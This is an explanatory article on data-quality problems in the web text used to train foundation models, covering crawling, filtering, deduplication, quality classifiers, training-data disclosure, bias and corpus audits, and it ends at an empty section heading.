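# Data quality problems in the web text used to train foundation models

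## Web text as training data

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) chose the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the base for other systems. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models. They learn largely from text, much of it from the open web, including reference works, shops, news sites, government pages and forums. People wrote this text for one another and for many purposes, and some of it is mistaken, joking, out of date or prejudiced. Research on data quality examines how much of this material reaches a model and how it affects the model.

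### From a forum post to a model's answer

Suppose a parent asks on a forum whether a baby should sleep on its back or its stomach, and another parent wrongly replies that the stomach is safer because a baby on its back could choke. Health authorities advise laying babies on their backs, since sleeping on the stomach raises the risk of sudden infant death. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches, saves the thread, which ends up in a training corpus.

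Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, and an English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "a baby should sleep on its", it might give "back" a probability of 0.6 and "stomach" 0.2. The training software looks up the next token in the thread and computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The thread continues with "stomach", so the penalty is about 1.6, whereas "back" would have given a penalty of about 0.5. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that "stomach" becomes slightly more probable in that position. It repeats this process across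 the whole corpus. The penalty does not depend on whether the sentence is true, so a false reply trains the model in the same way as a correct one.

Pretraining produces a base model. Given the parent's question, a base model continues the text as a web page might, perhaps with another forum reply or three more questions. To get a usable assistant, developers fine-tune the model, which means they adjust its pretrained weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes this as giving the model examples of appropriate outputs, for instance for a particular domain. For the parent's question, the examples could be several thousand health questions with answers by clinicians.

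Retrieval does not change a model's weights. When a parent asks a chatbot about infant sleep, a search program fetches documents, such as a health service's page on the subject, and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This works because large models can use information in the prompt without further training. Bommasani and colleagues write that nobody had specifically trained GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, to do this or expected that it could.

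An answer can draw on both the model's weights and the pages a search program retrieves, and errors in the two need different repairs. A retrieved page is a readable document with an address and often a date, so a hospital that finds a mistake in one of its pages can replace it the same afternoon. The weights have no separate entry for a forum thread used in training, and no label showing where a claim about babies came from. Deleting the thread from the corpus does not change a finished model until someone retrains it. Retrieval does not guarantee a better source, because the search program may fetch the same thread that caused the model's error.

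### Why developers use the web

Earlier machine learning relied heavily on examples that people had labelled by hand, and the cost of labelling limited the size of datasets. Next-token prediction avoids this limit because the correct answer is always the next word of the text. Models can train on any text, and the web has more of it, on more subjects, than any other source. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says it uses public web data because the data's breadth builds the model's general knowledge of the world.

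Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, provides a free archive of more than 300 billion web pages, and most open training corpora derive from it. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that two weeks of crawling collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, totalling 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. About a third of the URLs had not been visited in any earlier crawl.

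A web-scale corpus is a collection of terabytes of text, mostly from crawls like these, and such corpora have grown quickly. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for its V4 models. Not all of this is web text, since developers add licensed material, scientific papers and text that other models wrote. At three-quarters of a word per token, a thousand people reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 180 years to read the DeepSeek data. Developers therefore rely on automatic quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that keep or discard each document.

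### What developers disclose

The leading laboratories describe their corpora only in outline. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of training content on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest band on the form. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and gives categories for the sites OpenAI's own crawler visited, including "community and general-interest sites". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists the same size band and also names Common Crawl. It describes crawled domains by type of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and by endings such as .com and .org. Neither summary has enough detail to determine whether a given parenting forum was in the corpus.

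The size bands in the EU disclosure add little information. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, notes that the top band has no upper limit, so it includes both Grok 4.5, a flagship model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and an open model with only three billion weights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the limited detail as a compromise that protects trade secrets. Sokhansanj recounts that xAI has also cited trade secrets in court to oppose a similar Californian law.

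Some developers show that fuller disclosure is possible. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the European summaries using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). On the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the small developer Pleias has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 has a C and a D+. The lab had found 80 summaries, and another 46 models that it believed needed a summary but didn't have one. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that cited Common Crawl had not said which of its many dated versions they used, so readers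 cannot check the archive itself.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque topics. The 2025 edition also rewrote the indicators and added new companies, so the fall is not due only to changes in the companies' behaviour. In the index's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scores zero for disclosing how it acquires data, having said only that the data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers.

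This secrecy limits what outside researchers can establish. They can count the errors in open corpora and train small models on known text. But they must rely on inference for the largest commercial models, and it is least reliable where a company's private filtering differs from published methods.

### Kinds of problem

Some defects, such as spam and garbled text, are visible on the page. They include keyword lists, menus, cookie notices and stray code that extraction software mistakes for content. The saved copy of the sleep thread might open with a string of navigation links and close with an advertisement for diet pills. Perełkiewicz and Poświata (2024), in *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-Mined Corpora*, report that rows of punctuation, HTML tags and scraps of page headers are among the most frequent sequences in several well-known open corpora. A simple rule can catch much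 of this, because spotting it doesn't require understanding the page's subject.

Wrong answers are harder to detect. The reply about choking is fluent, relevant and well spelled, and only someone who knows the medical evidence can tell that it is false. Text not meant literally is a different problem. If a third parent jokes that her daughter sleeps hanging from the curtain rail like a bat, no reader takes it as advice, but the tokens are the same as in a sincere report. Other claims were once accepted but are now outdated. A grandmother who writes that the hospital told her in 1985 to put the baby on its stomach is probably telling the truth, since many doctors recommended that position until research reversed the advice. Archives keep such pages alongside their corrections. OpenAI, for example, says its crawled data was collected from roughly March 2013 to May 2026.

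Text can be biased even if every sentence in it is accurate. For most of the twentieth century, most doctors were men and most nurses were women, and a model trained on text that recorded this faithfully learns to expect "he" after "the doctor said". This is called historical bias. It comes from unequal or mistaken practices and beliefs of the past that the text records accurately, so removing false pages would not remove it.

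Representation bias arises when a corpus holds too much or too little text from some groups, languages or subjects. C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, is a clear example. Research reviewed by Perełkiewicz and Poświata found that 51.3% of the sites sampled from it were hosted in the United States and 0.03% in Nigeria, one of the largest English-speaking countries. Host location is a rough proxy, as Nigerians also post on American sites. Still, a model trained on C4 may have seen very little text about a medicine that pharmacies sell only under a Nigerian brand name.

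Duplicates give the copied text too much weight in the corpus. If thirty advice sites copy one parent's reply about choking, the model is trained on that opinion thirty times, much as if thirty parents had agreed. One analysis of 84 Common Crawl snapshots found that exact copies made up about 40% of the data. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise a passage word for word, and it raises the odds that a test question appeared in the training data.

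The remaining kind is machine-generated text, which varies the most in quality. Automatic translation produced much of the non-English text in Common Crawl, and Perełkiewicz and Poświata write that its typical errors include altered dates, names, prices and percentages in otherwise normal sentences. Such an error could change a dose on a translated page about infant medicine. Developers also generate training text deliberately. OpenAI used its earlier models to make training data for GPT-6 Astra, partly to fill gaps in languages and subjects where human text is scarce. The problem is unchecked machine text that looks like any other web page. According to The Decoder's article *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data for V4.

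### Three meanings of "quality"

Almost every developer claims to filter for quality, but the word has at least three meanings. To engineers, it usually means text that raises a model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It can also mean text that is true, or text that represents people fairly, both in the proportions of different groups and in the terms it uses for them.

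Even the engineering meaning of data quality is unsettled, and two reasonable definitions of good text can produce models that perform differently. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compares a filter built from the examples of good text used by DCLM, a project on corpus design, with one built from those of FineWeb-Edu, which favours pages that resemble textbooks. On French benchmarks, training on the text that the DCLM-style filter kept gave better results, while the textbook-style filter did no better than the baseline. This may be because textbook quality is harder for the classifier to recognise, not because textbook-like text is less useful for training.

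A text can meet one of the three meanings of quality and fail another. A childcare manual from 1980 has clear prose and orderly explanations, so a filter that looks for educational writing would probably keep it, including its outdated advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. The same filter could easily remove a correct reply written in dialect and full of typing errors. Filtering can also make a dataset less fair. In C4, the filtering meant to remove offensive pages also removed text about sexual orientation, medicine and health, and text in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English. Truth and fairness can also conflict, because an accurate archive of who held which jobs in 1960 is a poor guide to who should get them now. OpenAI writes that it "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but does not say which of these meanings it measured.

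### Why inherited errors matter in regulated domains

A regulated domain is a field in which the law imposes duties on decisions or advice. The main examples are medicine, lending, hiring and legal practice. Organisations in these fields, such as hospitals, banks and employers, seldom build foundation models. They are deployers, which means they use a model built by someone else.

If a maternity clinic's chatbot tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, the clinic may be held responsible for the advice, even though the mistake came from a training corpus it has never seen and cannot edit. The clinic can test the chatbot's answers and choose which documents it retrieves from, but it cannot find the online thread containing the mistake or learn how many copies of it the model was trained on. The supplier's public summary of the training data will not help with either.

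The mistake is also unlikely to stay in one clinic. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every system adapted from a foundation model can inherit its flaws, and they called the concentration of many uses on a few models homogenization. Nurses in different hospitals make different mistakes, and a colleague often catches them. But if several hospitals build their chatbots on the same model, a parent who seeks a second opinion from another hospital's chatbot may get the same wrong answer.

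## How a web crawl becomes a training corpus

After a crawler saves the forum thread about infant sleep, the thread must pass several automatic steps before any model trains on it. Software extracts the text from the page, identifies its language, applies rules about its form, removes copies and scores what is left. Developers then decide how heavily to weight each source, and many now have a model rewrite some of the pages.

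FineWeb, an English corpus from the company Hugging Face, is one of the best-documented examples. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested each step by training small models that were identical except for their data, more than 70 in all, and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks of common sense and school knowledge. "Better" text in FineWeb therefore means text that raised those scores. The corpus shrank as follows:

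| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, language filter and basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Removal of near-duplicates within each crawl | 20 trillion |
| Further rules (the finished FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Educational classifier (the subset FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

### Which pages the crawler fetches

No crawler copies the whole web. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl took an average of about 53 pages from each of 41.2 million hosts. A busy parenting forum can have millions of threads, so the crawler's selection policy largely determines which ones reach the archive. Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that this selection limits every later stage, because no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

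The Russian company Yandex found that its crawl missed more useful pages than its filters removed. Its engineers took useful factual pages from the top five search results and looked for them in the company's data. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that 41% of these pages were missing from the raw crawl and that the filters removed another 24%, leaving 35% in the final corpus.

Most pipelines start from HTML pages and for a long time ignored PDFs, the format in which many official guidelines and reports appear. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* describes a corpus of more than 3 trillion tokens that the company built from PDFs alone.

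### Extracting the text

The extraction step turns a page's raw HTML into plain text. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, the text repeated across a site. They went back to the raw pages and used trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to isolate a page's main content. A model trained on trafilatura's output clearly outscored one trained on the ready-made text. Two years later, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) made the same choice for a Turkish model, for the same reason.

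In *ReScraper* (2026), which trains a single model to extract and clean pages, extraction alone removed 58% of the tokens. Most of this is presumably clutter. But the software has to guess where the content ends, and it can cut a correction in a sidebar, or the forum name and vote count that would mark a reply as a joke. Later steps work from the extracted text, so they cannot detect the omission.

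### Identifying the language

FineWeb next runs fastText, a lightweight classifier that identifies a page's language from its words and word fragments. FineWeb keeps pages with an English score of at least 0.65. A page that switches between English and another language can score below that threshold even if every sentence on it is useful.

A high score from a language filter is not evidence that a page makes sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a FineWeb page of machine-generated gibberish, made of English words in meaningless sentences, that the filter had rated English with a confidence of 0.985. Such pages are rare in the finished corpus. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one, and FineWeb retains about 3% of the archived pages of this type. Those pages got through because each filter checks some surface feature of the text, and a fluent enough page can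 have all of these features.

Text filters need different settings for different languages. A rule about average word length that suits English would work poorly on Turkish, which often uses one long word where English uses several. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the FineWeb recipe to other languages by setting its filters automatically from statistics of each language, because designing a pipeline by hand for every language doesn't scale. Automatic settings have limits, though. The MoganBert-TR developers ran FineWeb2's Turkish text through another Turkish quality filter before using it.

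### Rules about form

The next filters are simple rules that people wrote after looking at bad pages. Some of the best known were used to build C4, Google's 2019 corpus. They remove lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, lines that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy, and whole pages that contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket. The curly bracket rule is meant to remove stray code, but it can also remove programming tutorials.

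Penedo and colleagues trained separate models to test the rules that removed the most text. The punctuation rule gave the largest single improvement but removed about 30% of all tokens, so they left it out and looked for substitutes that would remove less. They computed more than 50 statistics, such as average line length, on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, and looked for values that were much more common in the worse one. This produced 16 candidate rules, and they kept three. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, these three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about one percentage point.

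Good pages can fail these rules because their lines are short, as in a poem or a table of doses by body weight. But the false reply about choking passes every rule because it is a paragraph of ordinary sentences with full stops.

C4's most criticised rule discarded any page that contained a single word from a list of "bad words". Such a list cannot distinguish pornography from a sexual-health leaflet, or an insult from a word that a community uses for itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite research showing that curation rules like this one disproportionately exclude text from and about minorities. FineWeb instead blocks adult sites by their web address. This keeps pages like the leaflet but lets more unwanted text through, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of documents in FineWeb could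 be considered toxic.

### Removing near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, take more work because comparing every pair among billions of pages is impractical. Most pipelines use MinHash, which estimates the similarity of two pages from short numerical signatures.

FineWeb's version first lists every run of five consecutive words on a page. The similarity *s* of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both pages. A hash function assigns each run a fixed but random-looking number, and the software records the smallest number for each page. Two pages get the same smallest number only if they share the run that produced it, which happens with probability *s*.

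One such match proves little, so FineWeb repeats the process with 112 hash functions and sorts the results into *b* = 14 bands of *r* = 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability *s*^*r*, and all the bands fail to agree with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The chance of catching the pair is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*

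For two pages with a similarity of 0.75, 0.75^8 is about 0.10, and 0.90^14 is about 0.23, so FineWeb catches 77% of such pairs. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, used 450 bands of 20, which takes 9,000 hashes per page and gives a sharper cut-off:

| Similarity *s* | Caught with 14 bands of 8 | Caught with 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
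| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

The formula measures shared wording, so deduplication can remove a correction while keeping many versions of the same error. Suppose a health site publishes a 300-word page that recommends putting babies to sleep on the stomach, and another site carries the same page with "stomach" corrected to "back". Changing one word alters at most five of the page's 296 five-word runs. If it alters five, the two pages share 291 of 301 distinct runs and have a similarity of 0.97, so MinHash will almost certainly treat them as duplicates. FineWeb keeps one page from each group of duplicates at random, so the correction has no better chance of being kept than the error. If thirty parents post the same wrong advice in their own words, their posts will share hardly any five-word runs, and all thirty will stay.

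Some developers also remove pages that are too similar in meaning. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) describes doing this by comparing embeddings, which are numerical summaries of each page's content. Together with the removal of exact copies, this cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because the developers had combined several corpora that all derive from Common Crawl.

Removing more duplicates does not always improve a corpus. When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls together, working back from the newest, and benchmark scores barely improved. They then examined a crawl from 2013, of which only about 10% had survived. A model trained on the surviving text did worse than one trained on the removed text, which they had deduplicated separately. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, so the older crawl loses its copies and is left with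 text heavy in ads and lists of keywords. FineWeb therefore removes duplicates only within each crawl. A page that Common Crawl fetched in ten different crawls can appear in FineWeb ten times, even if it contains errors.

### Scoring pages with a classifier

A lot of well-formed but worthless text passes the rules. To rank what remains, developers train a classifier on examples of text they consider good. For GPT-3, an early case, many of the positive examples came from WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. The negative examples were ordinary pages from Common Crawl. According to Held's lecture slides, *Data, Data, and Data*, the developers trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart, then ran it over the crawl and kept the pages it misclassified as positive.

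A little algebra shows what such a score measures. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of finding a page like *x* among the positive examples, and *C*(*x*) the probability of finding one in the ordinary crawl. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both, the best score it can give is

score(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / (*P*(*x*) + *C*(*x*))

A kind of page that is four times as common among the positives as in the crawl gets a score of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Whether a page is true can affect its score only indirectly, if true pages are more common among the positives or read differently from false ones.

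FineWeb-Edu selects pages using a language model's judgment instead of a ready-made set of good pages. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the grades and applied it to all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, keeping pages with a grade of at least 3. Llama's instructions contain five criteria, which award points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear style and depth but do not mention accuracy. The classifier's reported F1 score of 82%, which reflects both missed pages and false alarms, measures its agreement with Llama's grades, not with human grades.

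The filter works for its intended purpose. On ARC, a test of school science questions, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57%, against 46% for one trained on FineWeb. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the score rose from 33% to 37%. Educational pages are probably more accurate than the average web page, since people who write lessons tend to check them. A model that answers more science questions correctly has, in that sense, learned more truths. But educational value is only correlated with accuracy, and the correlation fails for a well-organised page that teaches something false, such as one from the 1980 childcare manual.

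Few filters check whether text is true. *CORTEX* (2026) compares pipelines and reports that neither C4 nor DCLM assesses factual accuracy. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes an exception, a misinformation classifier applied to pages from websites that its developers had already judged to be high quality. Detecting misinformation is harder than filtering for quality because it requires factual knowledge of every subject the pages cover.

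### What the classifiers discard

The classifier filters used for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu each removed about 90% of the data, so even a small error rate discards a large amount of good text. Yandex's engineers compared two classifiers, with half a billion and 8 billion weights, that looked about equally accurate in tests but ranked documents quite differently. When they put back the pages that the larger classifier had scored above 0.8, benchmark results improved more consistently than with any other addition, so the smaller one had been rejecting valuable text. Running the larger classifier on everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so they settled on a cascade of filters that keeps about 95% of the relevant documents and uses less than a tenth of the GPU-hours.

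Quality filtering is especially likely to remove rare facts. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) reports that standard filtering discards the little-visited pages where these facts are concentrated. For example, a page about an uncommon drug interaction may be useful but look unlike the examples of good pages used to train the filter, because it is on an amateurish site that few people link to.

Filtering for educational content also changes the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, finance and law. A bank or law firm that uses a model trained on such a corpus may find it weaker in the firm's own field simply because of this filtering.

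The filters also affect whose writing a model learns from. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), whose study is presented in Held's slides, tested a GPT-3-style filter on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The papers shared a website template, so differences in page design can't explain much of the result. Scores varied with an article's topic and length, and with the social and economic standing of the school's area. Articles from schools in poorer areas tended to score lower because they resembled the filter's positive examples less, not because they were less truthful.

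Penedo and colleagues found a similar sign in their own tests of FineWeb. They measured the perplexity of models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu when predicting text from various sources. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for the FineWeb model and 575 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On tweets in white-aligned English, it was 99 for the FineWeb model and 192 for the FineWeb-Edu model. Training on FineWeb-Edu's textbook-like pages made both sets of tweets harder to predict, but perplexity rose more for African American English, which the FineWeb model already predicted less well.

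Quality classifiers can distort the benchmark scores that developers use to choose them. A study by Godey and colleagues found that neural quality filters amplify benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. Exam questions look educational, so a filter that favours educational text would be expected to keep web pages that contain them. Part of a filter's apparent benefit may therefore come from the model having been trained on the test questions.

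Developers have responded with softer methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026) scores each page with three classifiers and ranks it by the highest score. One classifier is FineWeb-Edu's, and another was trained on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people answer questions in plain language, so a clear answer can rank well without reading like a textbook. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages into quality tiers and repeating the better tiers more often during training. It also describes testing the classifier on hand-picked hard cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects, the kind C4's word list would have deleted. Both methods favour a wider range of text, but a false page that resembles any of the favoured styles still benefits.

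### Mixing the sources

A training corpus combines filtered web text with other sources. *SwaFlow* (2026) lists the proportions of Dolma 3 Mix, an open corpus used for the OLMo models: 76% web pages, 14% scientific PDFs, 7% code, and small amounts of mathematics and research papers. Wikipedia, which volunteers constantly correct, makes up only 0.04% of the tokens, although copies and paraphrases of its articles also appear in the web portion.

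Many developers choose such proportions by judgment, but Marin, an open project, fits them to data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team combined 152 open datasets, removing duplicates across all of them and any document that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. The team sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups. It fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the weight of each group, and used the predictions to set the final weights.

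Choosing the mixture by regression replaces guesswork with measurement, but only for abilities that the benchmarks cover. If no benchmark tests knowledge of infant care, the regression has no basis for weighting a paediatric society's pages above a parenting forum's. The weighting also multiplies any remaining errors, since a false page in a group that the mixture repeats five times has five times the influence it would have in a group that appears once.

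### Rewriting pages with a model

In the newest step, a language model rewrites web pages into cleaner text, such as encyclopedia-style passages or lists of questions and answers. Developers do this partly because strict filters leave too little text for long training runs, and rewriting lets them train a model on the same content in different words. Rewriting can also make rejected pages usable. The Youtu-VL 2.0 developers, for example, rewrite pages that a filter rejected because many of them contain useful content despite being noisy or templated.

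NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC* reports that a model generated 1.9 trillion of the corpus's 6.3 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the best portion of the corpus scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM. The full corpus only matched DCLM on that test, but it had four times as many unique tokens of real text, which helps in longer training runs. These gains can't be credited to rewriting alone, because NVIDIA also combined several classifiers and relied less on filtering rules.

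A model that rewrites a web page can damage it by omitting facts or inventing them. *AFCS* (2026) warns that a model rewriting a whole page may leave out precise dates and table rows, and its method extracts the facts first and then generates text for each of them. On a medical page, the missing row might be the dose for newborns. The model can also fill a gap with something plausible that the source never stated, because it generates each token from learned probabilities. The ReScraper developers checked their rewritten pages for faithfulness to the source.

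A faithful rewrite keeps its source's errors and can make them harder to notice. A faithful rewrite of the forum reply about choking would still give the wrong advice about the stomach, but in the even tone of a reference work, without the spelling mistakes and the "just my experience" that might have made a reader cautious. It would also score higher on a quality classifier than the original. Checking a rewrite against its source catches what the model added or dropped, but not errors in the source itself. The effect of training on machine-written text is separate from these copying errors and depends on how much of that text there is.

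### What publishers' withdrawal leaves

All of these steps work on what the crawler was allowed to collect, which is changing. A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file named robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but studies in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. About 11% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. A quarter of the thousand most visited sites blocked GPTBot.

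Blocking varies with a news outlet's factual reliability and political position. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8% of those rated mixed and under 4% of those rated low. By political position, 58% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 20% of left-leaning outlets and 4% of right-leaning ones. The ratings are one organisation's judgments, but gaps this wide would remain even if a fair number of outlets were rated differently.

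The available text has shifted as one would expect from these numbers. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share of hyperpartisan material grew by 29% on the right and 19% on the left in relative terms. A comparison of two dates can't show how much of this is due to blocking, because Common Crawl's choice of pages and the news business also changed in those years. News from highly factual sources was a tiny part of the corpus to begin with, so the effect on a model's general knowledge may be small. The effect could be larger for recent events, which have fewer other sources.

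More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl from those pages. Yet the share of FineWeb that scores at least 3 for educational value rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read this as a sign that educational quality has not decayed. They may well be right, but the classifier measures how educational a page looks, so it would also give a good score to a weaker site that replaced a blocked one, if its explanations were tidy.

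Blocking a crawler only affects new crawls, so Common Crawl's archive still holds pages collected before their publishers objected. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that Digital Content Next, a trade body for major American publishers, has sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop the crawling and delete what it has already collected. Common Crawl's public list of sites that have asked to opt out includes the BBC, The Guardian, Reuters and the Associated Press, and one entry covers more than 900 news websites. If the old articles stay and new ones are not added, a corpus could include a newspaper's 2019 report on a drug but not its 2026 report that regulators have withdrawn the drug.

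Some developers can pay to keep their access to sites that block other crawlers. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, have licensing agreements and allow OpenAI's crawlers while blocking those of its competitors. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) notes that the largest companies seem to have moved to their own crawlers, while open models still depend on Common Crawl. Small developers and researchers who study open corpora will therefore be the first affected as sites block crawlers.

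Developers can also avoid this problem by using only text that nobody can withdraw. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled Common Corpus from works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. So far, models trained on such text have performed worse. According to Held's slides, a model trained on a similar collection, the Common Pile, was about three years behind the best open models of the time. Works that are out of copyright also tend to be old, so they contain more of the outdated medicine and past prejudice that a careful developer would want to avoid.

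## What audits find in filtered corpora

Pipeline filters mostly check a page's form, so the text they keep can still be bad in other ways. Researchers audit the finished corpora to find out how much of the text is bad. These corpora are too large to read in full. The Slovak portion of FineWeb2 alone has 26.5 million documents, and reading one a minute without a break would take a person about 50 years. Auditors therefore read small samples and write rules that a computer can apply to every document.

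### How to audit a corpus that is too large to read

Suppose an auditor draws 100 documents at random and judges 8 of them to be spam. The best estimate for the whole corpus is 8%, but another draw might have contained 5 or 12. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If *p* is the share of bad documents in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

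If an audit finds 8 bad documents in a random sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for the share of bad documents in the corpus runs from 4% to 15%. If it finds 2 in 25, which is also 8%, the interval runs from 2% to 25%. The formula doesn't use the size of the corpus, so 100 random documents give as precise an estimate for a billion documents as for a million.

Random samples work poorly for rare defects. In a sample of 300 documents, a defect that affects 5% of the corpus will turn up about 15 times, but one that affects 0.1% will usually not turn up at all. To find rare defects, auditors write a rule, such as "the page's address ends in web.app", and run it over the whole corpus. This gives an exact count of the matching pages, but the rule can match good pages too, so someone still has to read a sample of the matches. That reader should be blinded to which rule selected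 each document, because a reader who knows that a page came from a suspected spam site is more likely to call it spam. The reader should also get some documents drawn at random as a control.

### Small languages with almost no usable text

Developers used to judge multilingual corpora mainly by how well models trained on them performed, usually in widely spoken languages. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues worked with 51 volunteers to read samples from 205 corpora. Each corpus was one language's portion of a public dataset such as mC4, the multilingual version of C4. They read up to 100 random lines per corpus and marked whether each line was in the right language, in another language or not language at all. Where a dataset paired sentences with translations, they also checked whether the two matched.

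Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and in 87, less than half of the text was usable. Much of the text labeled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. Much of the text labeled as Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

These problems had gone largely unreported partly because they are hard to see in overall averages. Across the audited languages in mC4, an average of 72% of lines were correct if each language counts equally, but 93% if languages are weighted by size, because English alone supplies 36% of the sentences. A developer who samples the whole dataset will therefore see mostly clean text, even if a model trained on it learns the wrong language for Shona.

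Better language identification only partly solved the problem. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger identifier to the worst corpora of paired sentences, the median share of correct pairs rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also discarded more than three-quarters of the correct pairs. For Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, filtering cut the corpus from 22,000 sentences to about a thousand, and only a third of those were in the right language.

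"Correct" in this audit meant text in the right language with a roughly matching translation. The annotators were told to be lenient and did not check facts. The audit also did not measure the share of machine-generated text, which Kreutzer and colleagues called an important gap.

### A content farm in Slovak FineWeb2

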